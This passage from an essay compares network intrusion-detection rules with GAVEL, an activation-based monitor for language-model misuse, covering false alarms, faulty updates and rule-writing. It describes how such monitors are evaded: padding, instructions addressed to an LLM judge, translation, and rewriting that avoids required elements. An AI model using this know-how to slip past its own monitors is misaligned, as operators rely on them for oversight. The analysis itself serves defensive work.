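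GAVEL resisted padding because its window usually covered the whole conversation, so harmless text didn't push earlier elements out of it. But padding also gives the detector more tokens that it could flag by mistake, so the test needed a matching set of padded harmless dialogues. For the three disguises, Rozenfeld and colleagues report only the share of harmful dialogues caught, so some of GAVEL's apparent robustness could come from flagging long conversations more often.

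The instructions addressed to the monitor worked on GPT-4 because it follows instructions in text. GAVEL's detector can't follow instructions, so it doesn't have this weakness. Better judges might shrink this advantage but probably won't eliminate it. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a current model would very likely be harder to distract or hijack.

Languages are another way to change the words without changing the meaning. All of GAVEL's excitation texts were in English, but Rozenfeld and colleagues also tested four of the nine rules on dialogues in Spanish and Mandarin:

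| Rule | English | Spanish | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-LGBTQ content | 100% | 95% | 94% |
| Phishing | 95% | 95% | 86% |
| Delusion | 90% | 95% | 90% |
| Tax-authority scam | 86% | 97% | 98% |

False-positive rates were at most 2%. A signature for an English phrase would have caught none of the translated dialogues, so the result is good evidence that the detector learned something more general than wording. But Spanish and Mandarin are among the most common languages on the internet, and a small model may represent threats less clearly in a language that was rare in its training data.

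Another test covered covert marketing, in which a model gave medical advice that appeared unbiased while secretly promoting a particular service. The rule required a healthcare topic, either deception or promotion, and either trust-building or role-playing. GAVEL caught 73% of 250 such conversations, and GPT-4 caught 24%. Reading activations should help most in cases like this, because the text of any single answer can look normal. GAVEL wrongly flagged one of 100 harmless conversations, but with so small a sample, the rate in regular use could be several times higher.

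### When the concept itself changes

GAVEL caught 86% of the tax scams before they were rewritten and 71% afterwards, which is the figure in the table of disguises. GPT-4 caught 91% of the rewritten scams when it had GAVEL's definitions and all of them when it didn't, so the conversations were still recognisable as scams.

A likely explanation is that the rewriting softened the threats that the rule requires. A scammer can pose as a helpful official sorting out a small problem before a deadline, and the victim may still pay. If so, the scam's method changed, which Bianco ranks as the hardest kind of change for an attacker to make, and a language model made that change when someone asked it to be subtle.

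Like the tax scam rule, the rules for SQL injection and elections have two required elements and no alternatives, but GAVEL's catch rate on them rose slightly after the rewriting, to 95% and 100%. The difference seems to be whether the misuse can occur without one of the required elements. Election propaganda has to mention electoral politics, whereas a tax scam can work without an open threat. Signatures for vulnerabilities work for the same reason, since they match something that every exploit needs.

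For each element joined by AND, rule writers can ask whether someone could still do the same harm without it. If so, they should add alternatives, for example by letting the tax rule fire on either a threat or a request for payment. But each alternative also gives the rule another way to fire on harmless conversations, such as one where a model explains how to pay a tax bill.

This result also weakens the view of Rozenfeld and colleagues that avoiding an element undermines the attack, which is true of some elements but apparently false of others. They call an attempt to cause harm without activating the relevant elements a "CE-level jailbreak" (CE stands for cognitive element) and leave it to future work. None of the three disguises was designed to do this. The padding and the instructions were aimed at a monitor that reads text, and the rewriting model had information that it was being monitored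 but apparently not about which elements to avoid. The GAVEL results therefore show how well activation rules work against attackers who don't know about them.

Other research has found that determined adversaries can defeat activation monitors. A rule that names a method is hard to evade only if its detector responds whenever that method is used. GAVEL's detector was trained on a limited set of examples, so it is bound to miss some threats, just as the Sigma rules missed some commands.

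### Should the rules be public?

An attacker can learn from a public rule what the defender is watching for. Anyone who reads GAVEL's tax rule can see that it requires a threat. Publishing the excitation texts as well reveals more, because an attacker could use them to build a similar detector and practise evading it, much as malware writers test their programs against antivirus software.

Security teams have accepted this risk for decades with Snort and Sigma. They get rules that thousands of people can check and correct, and many attackers never read the rules or don't bother to adapt. Public rules can also help defenders find evasions. Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues could test 292 rules because Sigma is open, and AMIDES uses the same rules as its examples of malicious activity, so each organisation doesn't have to collect its own attacks.

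Keeping rules secret offers less protection than it seems to. In 2005 researchers analysed a copy of a commercial product and worked out signatures that its vendor had kept secret. A chatbot that refuses a request as soon as a rule fires also reveals something about the rule with each refusal, even if the rule is unpublished. Silent alerts reveal less, but they let the model finish the harmful answer.

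If a library distributes probe weights, everyone with the same model runs the same detector, and one successful evasion works against all of them. GAVEL's detectors vary between owners, which makes its rules hard to test but could also make them harder to attack, because an evasion that works on one owner's detector might fail on another's. Nobody has measured this, and detectors trained on the same texts may well miss the same inputs.

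The case for publishing a rule is strongest when the misuse requires the elements the rule detects, because an attacker who knows the rule can change little to evade it. A rule that relies on optional elements loses more of its value once it is public. Operators could keep such rules private, along with their own thresholds and some extra training texts, but they would then have to maintain them without outside help.

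### Cheap variants written by AI

Language models can now produce variants of almost any program or message with very little effort. If this made signatures useless, the attacks of 2026 should show it. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but neither the attacks nor the weaknesses they exploited were new.

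The AI-driven attacks were also easy to notice. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the tools search so exhaustively that they create a lot of noise, although the NCSC warned that future tools might emphasize stealth more. Defenders who describe attack methods can still rely on most of what they know.

Descriptions of particular tools are losing value faster. Threat analysts told Johnson that hackers increasingly build new malware for each attack, which makes it harder to group malware into families or to recognise attackers by their tools. The Mutation Engine changed a virus's appearance but not its function. An AI model can write a different program for the same purpose, so creating a new tool may now take an attacker little more effort than getting a new domain name. Of the items in Bianco's ranking, only attackers' methods would then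 remain hard to change.

Attackers' methods may also change. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the NCSC described "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test of Britain's AI Security Institute. Nobody had planted a flaw in the test for the models to find. If attackers can routinely discover new flaws, signatures for known vulnerabilities will cover a smaller share of attacks.

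For activation rules, the stealthy rewriting in the GAVEL tests is already an example of variants written by AI. GAVEL caught at least 95% of them in eight of the nine categories. But an attacker with a cheap supply of variants can keep trying. Suppose a rule catches 95% of variants, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 20 gets through is

`1 − 0.95^20 = 64%`

Those 20 attempts would also set off about 19 alerts. If the operator closes the account at the third alert, the attacker succeeds only if one of the first three attempts gets through, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95^3, or 14%. Real attempts aren't independent, because similar variants tend to succeed or fail together, and an attacker can open new accounts. Even so, an imperfect rule is much more useful when someone acts on its alerts than when it only blocks each attempt and lets the attacker try again.

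An attacker can also avoid activation rules altogether by running an open model on their own computer without them. The NCSC found that the attackers were combining their tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The commercial models still run on their provider's computers, where the provider's rules apply. Running different software doesn't avoid a Snort sensor, because it monitors the victim's network.

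## False alarms and faulty updates

A rule that catches every variant of an attack is still useless if it flags so much harmless activity that nobody reads its alerts. This risk depends mostly on how rare the attacks are.

### Why most alerts are wrong

Three numbers determine precision, the share of flagged cases that are harmful: the base rate *b*, the true-positive rate (TPR) and the false-positive rate (FPR). Out of all cases, a share *b* × TPR is harmful and flagged, and a share (1 − *b*) × FPR is harmless and flagged. So

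`precision = (b × TPR) / (b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR)`

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied this formula to computer attacks. The fallacy is the habit of ignoring the base rate. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, a positive result means only a 1% chance of being sick, because the test flags about 100 healthy people for every sick one.

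Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day, one in 10,000 is harmful, and activation rules catch 95% of the harmful ones. That makes 95 correct alerts a day. GAVEL's false-positive rate averaged about 0.4% on harmless dialogues that resembled misuse. At that rate, there would be about 4,000 false alarms a day, and 2.3% of alerts would be correct. At the 8.8% rate it had on ordinary requests to an assistant, there would be about 88,000 false alarms a day, and 0.1% of alerts would be correct. If each alert takes a reviewer five minutes and reviewers work eight hours a day, the operator needs 43 reviewers in the first case and over 900 in the second. The second case is probably more realistic, since most of a chatbot's traffic is ordinary requests.

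The base rate of one in 10,000 is an assumption. The table shows the precision for other values, with 95% of harmful conversations caught in every case.

| Harmful conversations | FPR of 8.8% | FPR of 0.4% | FPR of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 71% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1% | 19% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 2.3% | 49% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.2% | 9% |

When harm is rare, about half the alerts are correct if the false-positive rate equals the base rate times the true-positive rate. For the chatbot, that is one false alarm per 10,500 harmless conversations. Reducing false alarms improves precision much more than catching more attacks does. With a false-positive rate of 0.4%, raising the true-positive rate from 70% to 95% lifts precision only from 1.7% to 2.3%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.04% then lifts precision to 19%.

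Axelsson arrived at a similarly strict requirement for a network with a couple of dozen users, a million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. A detector that caught 70% of the intrusions and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 harmless records would have a precision of 58%. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, its precision would be 2% even if it caught every intrusion. Several of the systems he found test results for had 10 to 1,000 times too many false alarms. He had no data on how many false alarms security staff would tolerate, but studies of people who run power stations and paper mills suggested that most stop trusting an alarm well before it is wrong half the time.

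An operator can make alerts more reliable by basing them on accounts instead of single conversations, because a scammer probably has many conversations. Suppose the system raises an alert only when rules have flagged at least three of an account's last 20 conversations. With a false-positive rate of 0.4% per conversation and independent errors, it would flag about one harmless account in 14,000. But errors tend to repeat within an account. A crime novelist who triggers the rule against threats once will probably trigger it again.

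### Every new rule adds false alarms

A false-positive rate of 0.1% may be tolerable for one rule, but a shared library could hold hundreds. If 200 such rules make independent errors, the share of harmless conversations that at least one of them flags is

`1 − 0.999^200 = 18%`

At a million conversations a day, the library would wrongly flag about 180,000. For the whole library's false alarm rate to stay at 0.01%, each rule could wrongly fire only once in two million harmless conversations.

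Real rules overlap, so they will sometimes wrongly flag the same conversation. For example, four of GAVEL's nine rules involve creating content. Depending on the overlap, 200 rules with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% each could flag from 0.1% to 20% of harmless conversations. GAVEL flagged 8.8% of ordinary requests. If its nine rules produce false alarms independently and equally often, each has a false-alarm rate of about 1%, and 200 such rules would flag 87% of ordinary requests.

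Network rulesets are much larger and don't have this problem to the same degree. Most rules at the SOC that Teuwen, Zambon and colleagues studied never fired. Of the 791 rules that fired and were meant to prompt an investigation, about 80% raised less than one alert a day, and a very small number caused most of the unnecessary work. Most signatures are silent because they need an exact string that harmless traffic never contains. A probe, by contrast, scores every conversation, and an operator who sets its threshold at the top 1% of harmless scores should expect regular false alarms. Combining elements with AND reduces them, but an activation library would probably still have far fewer silent rules than a network ruleset.

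The SOC treated another 9,000 or so rules as informational. Their alerts were too noisy to investigate on their own, so analysts used them only as supporting evidence for other alerts. The same approach would suit activation rules that detect something common, such as a model discussing payment.

### Six ways to write a quieter rule

Teuwen, Zambon and colleagues give six design principles for rules, four meant to reduce noise and two meant to keep rules from missing variants. One of their examples is a rule that looks for the default label Go programs attach to their web requests. A single harmless Go program can trigger an alert with every request it sends.

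The other rule flags incoming requests for the administrator page of ColdFusion, Adobe's software for running web applications. Most of its false alarms involved servers that didn't run ColdFusion. Even when a server did run it, analysts couldn't tell from the alert whether the visitor had got in.

| Principle | Change to a network rule | Counterpart in an activation rule |
|---|---|---|
| Match the harmful act itself rather than a proxy | Go: look for something specific to the malware | For phishing, require a request for a password, since a mention of personal information is only a proxy |
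| Alert only on success | ColdFusion: wait until the server grants access | Alert only if the model complies |
| Limit repeated alerts | Go: allow one alert per computer in a set period | Allow one alert per account per day |
| Add exceptions | Go: ignore requests with a header specific to Tailscale, a harmless networking program | Exempt a company that teaches staff to recognise phishing |
| Match what variants have in common | ColdFusion: cover related administrator addresses too | Accept any instruction to the victim, whether to click, send or download |
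| Allow different positions | Another web rule: accept the suspicious part anywhere in the address | Accept the elements in any order |

Checking whether a request succeeded takes two network rules. The first records a request for the administrator page but raises no alert. The second checks the server's reply and fires only if it contains the status code 200, which means success. An activation monitor could similarly use one detector on the user's request and another on the model's reply. GAVEL reads activations while the model writes, so a plain refusal should rarely trigger it, although a refusal that explains how phishing works might.

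The measured effects vary widely. In a group of 81 rules for attacks on publicly accessible software, matching the attack itself instead of a proxy reduced unneeded alerts from 0.51 to 0.10 per rule per day. In a small sample of nine rules for a flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging component, those that alerted only on successful attacks raised 36% fewer unneeded alerts, and those that limited repeat alerts raised 99% fewer. Exceptions had no significant effect, possibly because few rules had any and people tend to add them to rules that are already noisy.

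Teuwen, Zambon and colleagues also trained a classifier to estimate how often the SOC's public and commercial rules ignored these principles. By its estimate, 62% of the rules relied on proxies, 85% had no exceptions and 96% didn't limit repeated alerts. The people who share rules therefore leave much of the noise reduction to the people who use them. An activation library could ask contributors to include a default limit on repeated alerts with every rule, which takes very little effort to write.

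Exceptions need more care because attackers can exploit any whose conditions they control. Malware could add Tailscale's header to its own requests, and any user can tell a chatbot that a phishing message is for staff training. The staff training exception should therefore depend on an account that the operator has checked, not on what the user writes in the prompt.

### Correct alerts that nobody needs

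For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. Fourteen of the 20 surveyed agreed that their tools often raised false positives, and two disagreed. The title comes from a lead analyst who put the share of false positives at 99%.

In the interviews, however, many of these alarms were what one participant called benign triggers. The rule had matched exactly what its writer intended, but the activity was legitimate. One SOC's rule for detecting outdated versions of Java, for example, fired constantly because many companies still used them. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that benign triggers make up most of the 99%. This conclusion is based on analysts' impressions rather than a count of alerts, and most of the SOCs were in the security industry.

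Other alarms came from badly written rules. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "DROP TABLE" is also a database command that deletes data, so every sale set off the alarm for SQL injection. The SOC couldn't switch the rule off without losing its protection against real attacks. An activation rule would probably avoid this mistake, because a model is likely to represent furniture differently from a database command.

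Rules that detect meaning can still fire on benign content. When a model writes a blackmailer's letter for a novel, its activations do encode a threat, so a threat detector that fires is working correctly. GAVEL's elections rule has a similar problem because its wording covers any content about electoral politics. More training examples won't solve this. Someone has to narrow the rule or find out more about the user.

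Analysts often need facts from outside the alert. One team saw a large amount of unusual traffic from a new security tool that nobody had told them about. Another investigated many connections to an unfamiliar company, then learned that its customer had just bought that company. A shared rule can't include such facts. Whoever runs a chatbot has some facts of this kind, such as the account's history and a business's standing instructions to the model, and could display them next to the alert.

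Frequent false alarms also make people ignore real ones. In 2013, attackers installed malware on the network of the American retailer Target to steal customers' card data. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that Target's new detection software raised an alarm and a team in Bangalore passed it on to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The software could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had disabled that function. Most SOCs avoid automatic responses because they don't trust the alarms enough to risk disrupting the business. Automatic responses to activation rules would carry the same risk. A rule with a precision of 2.3% might be acceptable for raising alerts, but if it refused requests, about 98% of its refusals would affect harmless users.

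### Very long conversations

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash as it processes a prompt. Google has since used probes of this kind in public versions of Gemini. Long prompts were one of the main difficulties. The long harmless prompts in the tests averaged more than 900,000 tokens, most of them computer code that the researchers had added around a short request.

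A probe that scores every token has to combine the scores somehow. If it takes the average, 50 harmful tokens among 900,000 hardly change the result. If it takes the highest score, every token is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose that chance is one in a million per token and errors are independent. A prompt of 1,000 tokens then has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, but a prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance. Both problems appeared in the tests:

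| How the detector judges a long prompt | Attacks missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average over all tokens | 99% | 0.5% |
| Average that gives some tokens more weight | 88% | 0% |
| Highest value of a running average | 2% | 14% |
| Highest single tokens (three versions) | 0–0.4% | 8–82% |
| Highest weighted average over ten neighbouring tokens | 3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the text | 6% | 0.7% |

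Kramár and colleagues chose the ten-token probe, which they had trained only on short prompts, for their further experiments. Training an older design on long prompts gave similar results but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, because the activations no longer fit in the chips' memory.

GAVEL may have the same weakness as the probes that use the highest token score, because it counts an element as present if it appears even once in the window. The test dialogues had at most 18 exchanges, so GAVEL's published false-positive rates may be far below the rate for someone who works with a model all day in one conversation. Requiring two elements prevents fewer false alarms as the conversation grows, because both are likely to appear eventually. A shorter window therefore matters more in long conversations, except for rules against slow schemes such as romance scams.

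### A language model as the second check

A language model can check the prompts a probe flags, but running it on every prompt is expensive. Kramár and colleagues combined the two in a cascade with two thresholds. The system passes prompts that the probe scores below the lower threshold and flags those above the upper one. Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the prompts in between. Such a cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash also gave a lower error than the probe alone. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the cost saving is better established than the accuracy gain.

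"Error" here means a weighted average that reflects Google's priorities. False alarms on ordinary prompts have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless questions about security 2. One percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts therefore counts as much as ten points of missed attacks. In the example with a million conversations and 100 attacks, 1,000 false alarms count as much as one missed attack. A hospital or a bank might prefer a very different ratio, but ready-made thresholds from a shared library would reflect the priorities of whoever set them.

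Flash couldn't replace the rules in that example, even if the operator could afford it. It wrongly flagged 0.3% of short ordinary prompts, which would mean about 3,000 false alarms a day. It would be more useful as a check on the 4,095 conversations that the rules had already flagged. Flash missed 8.6% of short attacks, so about 87 of the 95 harmful conversations would remain. The number of false alarms left depends on whether Flash makes the same mistakes as the rules:

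| Assumption about Flash | False alarms left of 4,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Its errors are unrelated to those of the rules (0.3% wrongly confirmed) | 12 | 88% |
| It errs as often as on harmless security questions (14% wrongly confirmed) | about 560 | 13% |

The lower estimate is more plausible because harmless conversations that trigger a rule often resemble misuse. Even so, reviewers would get about 650 alerts a day instead of 4,095.

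The disadvantage is that an attacker then only has to fool the second model. In tests by Rozenfeld and colleagues, padding cut GPT-4's catch rate to 23%, so a system that required GPT-4 to confirm every alert could catch no more than that. A newer model would probably do better. The operator can also keep the upper threshold, so conversations with very high scores go straight to a person whatever the second model decides.

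### Two updates that disabled computers

False alarms usually waste time, but they can do far more damage when software acts on them automatically. On April 21, 2010, the antivirus company McAfee released signature file 5958. Its signature for the W32/Wecorl.a virus also matched `svchost.exe`, the program that runs many of Windows' background services, so McAfee's software quarantined it. According to Microsoft's *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file*, the computers then shut down, and some crashed. The problem seemed to affect only Windows XP with Service Pack 3.

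Many companies used a central McAfee program to update all their computers. According to DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*, this program spread the faulty file faster, but it couldn't deliver the repair because the affected computers lost their network connection. McAfee's instructions, reprinted in ABC11's *McAfee issues manual fix*, warned customers not to restart a computer until they had repaired it.

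*Follow-up* (Jason, 2010) gives a customer's account of a briefing by a McAfee engineer. An employee had changed McAfee's test environment to match that of a government customer, and nobody had changed it back, so the tests missed the conflict with Windows XP. McAfee also had no quick way to withdraw a file once it was on the company's distribution servers.

This signature had a tiny false-positive rate across all the files on a computer. It matched one harmless file, but Windows couldn't run without that file. An average rate can hide the same danger in an activation rule. Suppose a tax adviser's chatbot warns clients about penalties for late payment, and the detector in a rule against tax scams misclassifies these warnings as threats. The rule might flag only 0.01% of conversations worldwide but nearly all of this adviser's. If the rule makes the chatbot refuse flagged conversations, the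 chatbot stops working.

The second faulty update came from CrowdStrike, whose security software looks for suspicious behaviour on computers. On July 19, 2024, an update to its detection rules caused what CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) calls a "widespread outage" of Windows computers. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between two numbers:

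1. In February 2024, CrowdStrike introduced a new type of rule for attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. Its definition had 21 fields, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20 values.
2. The first rules of this type accepted anything in the 21st field, so the software never needed the missing value. The automated tests did the same.
3. On July 19, a new rule required a particular value in the 21st field. The program that checks rules before release assumed that all 21 values existed, and approved it.
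4. On customers' computers, the software tried to read the 21st value, reached past the end of the list into other memory, and crashed Windows.

About 99% of the affected software's usual installations were online again by July 29.

The update contained only data, but it still crashed the program that read it, on a great many computers at once. Switching from signatures to behavioural rules therefore doesn't remove the danger of a bad update. The crash wasn't a false alarm, since the rule didn't flag anything harmless as an attack, so it provides no evidence on whether behavioural rules are more accurate than signatures.

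Activation rules could fail in a similar way. If a library adds a rule that uses a 24th cognitive element, an operator whose detector covers only 23 can't check for the new one. Depending on the code, the rule might never fire, or the monitor might crash. The operator should check for missing elements before installing a rule and decide in advance whether a monitor failure will stop the model, causing an outage, or leave it running unmonitored.

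### Testing and releasing in stages

Testing a rule on harmless conversations is an obvious precaution, but it takes surprisingly many of them. If the rule has a false-positive rate of *p*, the chance that it raises no false alarms on *n* harmless conversations is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So a rule that passes the test with no false alarms could still plausibly have a false-positive rate of up to about 3/*n*.

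Several of GAVEL's rules raised no false alarms on 500 harmless dialogues. Their true false alarm rate on such dialogues could still be 0.6%, or 6,000 per million. To show that the rate is below 0.01%, an operator needs about 30,000 harmless conversations with no false alarms. The operator can use unlabeled conversations and have reviewers read only the ones the rule flags. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 30,000 contains only about three harmful ones.

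The sample should also cover unusual customers, who may be too rare to appear in it by chance. After the 2010 incident, McAfee planned a laboratory where it could test new signatures on copies of standard computer set-ups submitted by customers. Businesses could likewise contribute typical harmless conversations to an activation library, though many would have to invent them to protect their users' privacy.

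Operators could also train several GAVEL detectors on the same texts and keep the one with the fewest false alarms, since each detector takes little compute to train. Kramár and colleagues used a similar method with probes, training each type 100 times from different random starting values and keeping the version that did best on separate data. Changing the probe's design improved accuracy much more than this selection did.

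Releasing a rule in stages limits the damage from errors that tests miss. CrowdStrike now sends each new rule to a small test group and then to progressively larger ones. At each stage it checks for crashes, slowdowns and spikes in false positives, and it can withdraw the rule. Customers can also choose when and where they receive updates. For an activation rule, the first stage might be 1% of a million daily conversations. A rule with an expected false-positive rate of 0.1% should raise about ten false alarms a day in that group, so 100 would be a clear warning. At an expected rate of 0.01%, the operator would see about one a day and would need more time to check that the rate was as expected.

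Delaying updates also has risks. Jason reports that one piece of advice at the McAfee briefing was to install updates late and let other customers discover the problems. He replied, "What happens if everybody delays?" At the SOC that Teuwen, Zambon and colleagues studied, a week's delay would have missed nearly a tenth of the incidents, because only rules no more than a week old caught them. With activation rules, operators can avoid much of this trade-off by letting a new rule raise alerts immediately but refuse requests only after it has passed the later stages.

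## Who writes new rules and how long they take

At the security operations centre that Teuwen, Zambon and colleagues studied, rules no more than a week old helped detect seven of the 42 incidents. Older rules missed four of those seven. A rule's age is counted from its release, so it doesn't include the time people took to notice the attack, obtain a sample, and write and test the rule. After the release, each organisation still has to install the rule.

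### How long attacks go unnoticed

A zero-day attack exploits a software flaw that nobody has publicly disclosed. Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, measured how long such attacks had been going on, using records from the antivirus company Symantec:

1. They took publicly known flaws and looked up which malware Symantec had linked to each one.
2. They collected the fingerprints of all the files that Symantec's software had detected as that malware.
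3. They searched for those files in a log of programs that 11 million computers had downloaded.

If a file that exploited a flaw appeared in the log before anyone disclosed the flaw, the file had been part of a zero-day attack. Bilge and Dumitras found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited this way from 2008 to 2011, and for 11 of them the early attacks were previously unknown. The attacks lasted between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, with a median of 8 months.

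These durations are probably too short. The log covered only some of the world's computers, so a file may have appeared earlier elsewhere. The sample also excludes attacks that nobody discovered. The count stops at disclosure, so it doesn't include any further wait for a rule.

Attackers used most of the 18 flaws against only a few computers at first. After disclosure, the number of attacks grew by a factor of 2 to 100,000. A rule written soon after disclosure is therefore too late for the first victims but in time for most of the others.

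In *The CVE Wayback Machine* (2023), Pauley, Barford and McDaniel compared the dates of attacks with the release dates of Snort rules. They kept about 300 servers running in Amazon's cloud, replaced each one after about ten minutes with another at a new address, and recorded the unsolicited traffic sent to them. Over two years they collected 3 terabytes, which they searched with Snort rules to find attacks on 63 newly published flaws.

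Disclosure achieved the right order of events, such as a defence being in place before the first attack, only 56% of the time. Yet existing rules could have stopped 95% of the exploit traffic. Both figures can be true because a rule can arrive after the first attack but before most of the others. If five attacks on a flaw come before the rule and 95 come after it, the rule can still stop 95% of them.

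The 95% assumes that everyone installs each rule on release and lets it block traffic, which most SOCs are reluctant to do. It also leaves out any attack that Snort had no rule for, because the researchers used the rules to find the attacks. Servers at random addresses mostly attract people who attack everyone, so the figure is weak evidence about attackers who choose their targets carefully.

Pauley and colleagues recommend telling the makers of intrusion detection systems about a flaw before the public announcement, so that the rule can come out at the same time or earlier. They argue that organisations can install rules more quickly and "confidently" than software updates. (After CrowdStrike's outage the following year, "confidently" looks optimistic.)

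Attackers now seem to leave defenders less time. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports, using the EU's database of software flaws, that the mean time from a flaw's publication to its exploitation fell from 3.9 years for flaws published in 2018 to 5 days for those published in 2026. But the data exaggerate the fall at both ends. The 2026 figure is too low because the data stop at July 1, 2026, so they don't yet include flaws published that year that attackers take a year to exploit.

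The earlier figure depends on when a flaw entered a European catalogue of exploited flaws. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, lists nearly all of the same flaws in its own catalogue, which opened only in November 2021. If the European dates follow CISA's, no flaw from 2018 could have a figure below about 2.8 years, however quickly attackers exploited it. CISA's dates also lag behind the first attacks. For half of the flaws that Pauley and colleagues compared, their servers recorded attacks more than 30 days before CISA listed the flaw.

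*Certifying Ghosts* also dates exploitation by the first public exploit code. By that measure, the time to exploitation fell from 2.3 years to about 3 hours. This method avoids much of the catalogue problem but not the early cut-off. The reported size of the fall isn't believable, but its direction is, since Britain's NCSC also reported faster attacks in 2026.

### Writing a rule takes minutes, writing a good one is harder

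Once someone has a sample, writing a first draft of a rule doesn't take long. For *How It's Made*, Teuwen and colleagues built SuriCap, a platform that records people's drafts as they write Suricata rules. In two-hour workshops, 60 participants produced 3,146 valid rules. After a warm-up, their main tasks were to detect a web server that reveals its settings, a malware download that starts with a spam email, and malware that lets an attacker control a computer remotely.

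Participants could see whether a draft passed a few of the tests. The platform also ran hidden tests with newer or less common versions of the attack, much as a published rule is applied to traffic its writer never saw. The table gives averages, and the last two columns cover both sets of tests.

| Task | Time to pass the visible tests | Attacks caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server that reveals its settings | 11 minutes | 51% | 88% |
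| Malware download | 21 minutes | 37% | 96% |
| Remote-control malware | 16 minutes | 52% | 94% |

The rules raised few false alarms but missed about half of the attacks. Published rules weren't clearly better. A rule from Emerging Threats caught 25% of the malware downloads, and two others caught 67% of the remote-control malware.

The first task shows why a draft rule can look finished when it isn't. PHP, a language many websites run on, has a function called phpinfo that displays the server's settings. A simple rule looks for "/phpinfo." in the address a visitor requests. It fires even if the server refuses the request, and it misses the attack if the page has another name or the visitor encodes the address. A better rule looks for "phpinfo" in the title of the page the server returns, which works whatever the address was. In the experiment, that rule got a perfect score on every test.

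Only about half of the participants kept working on a rule after it passed the visible tests, and most of those who did improved it little. In the phpinfo task, their changes made the rules worse on average at first. Without more recordings, they had to guess what other versions of the attack looked like.

Experience had no significant effect on the quality of the rules or how long they took to write. Rules written by three SOC professionals caught 65% of the attacks across all tasks, compared with 59% for the participants' rules. Three professionals are too few to measure the effect of expertise, and the study of 60 people may also have missed a real effect. Half of the participants learned the six design principles from *Ruling the Unruly* before writing their rules. Their rules followed the principles slightly better but performed no better on the tests.

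So a shared library doesn't need to accept rules only from experts, but it should give contributors plenty of test data. Testing is harder for activation rules than for intrusion signatures, because contributors can test them only on models they can run.

### Who pays for the rules

Cisco pays its Talos team to write Snort rules. It sells new rules by subscription and releases them free to other registered users 30 days later. Proofpoint sells one Emerging Threats ruleset and gives away another, which includes contributions from users. Sigma relies heavily on volunteers. Many security operations centers also spend a lot of time writing rules for their own customers' networks.

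A Snort rule doesn't change during those 30 days, so subscribers pay to get it early. That makes sense if rules catch the most when they are new, as the security company's own rules did in *Ruling the Rules*. But people who can't pay are then unprotected when they most need the rule. In Symantec's data, 42% of the flaws that malware exploited had exploits in circulation within 30 days of disclosure.

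There is less incentive to fix old rules than to write new ones. Teuwen and colleagues, drawing partly on the interviews in *Alert Alchemy*, report that SOCs commonly disable noisy rules from outside sources, and that rule writers seldom revise a rule in response to reported false alarms. Disabling a rule makes sense for a single SOC. Suppose an analyst spends an hour on a useful report, and the resulting fix saves 500 other organisations ten minutes each. Those organisations save about 83 hours in total, but the SOC that wrote the report saves no time because it had already disabled the rule.

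An activation library would probably get even fewer reports of false alarms. A useful report would have to include the conversation that caused the false alarm, which may be private. Even with the conversation, the maintainer might be unable to reproduce the problem, because a GAVEL rule runs on a detector that each owner trains separately. To find out whether the rule was too broad or that one detector was trained badly, the maintainer would need several detectors trained on the same texts.

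### The same steps for an activation rule

| Step | Network rule | GAVEL rule |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the attack | Often takes months if the flaw is undisclosed | The operator finds it in conversations, or a victim complains |
| Obtain a sample | A malicious file or recorded traffic | A description of the misuse may be enough |
| Write the rule | Minutes for a first draft | Software can draft it from the description |
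| Test it | On recorded attacks and harmless traffic | On conversations, separately for each owner's detector |
| Release it | For Snort, to subscribers first and others 30 days later | Publish the text |
| Install it | Download it | Load it if the detector knows every element, or retrain the detector first |

Misuse of a language model may take longer to notice than a network attack. A company whose files disappear knows something is wrong and can examine its computers. Someone who loses money to a phishing message usually can't tell whether a model wrote it, let alone which one. The model's operator has a record of the conversation but may never learn that someone was defrauded.

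With GAVEL, rule writers spend less time getting a sample. Writing a Snort signature requires knowing which bytes to look for, but someone who has only read about a new scam can describe it and invent examples for GAVEL. Rozenfeld and colleagues also released a tool that generates the elements, the rule and the excitation texts from a user's ordinary-language description of the area and the misuse. The tool can reuse elements from an existing collection, so that the library doesn't fill up with different versions of the same element, such as "makes a threat".

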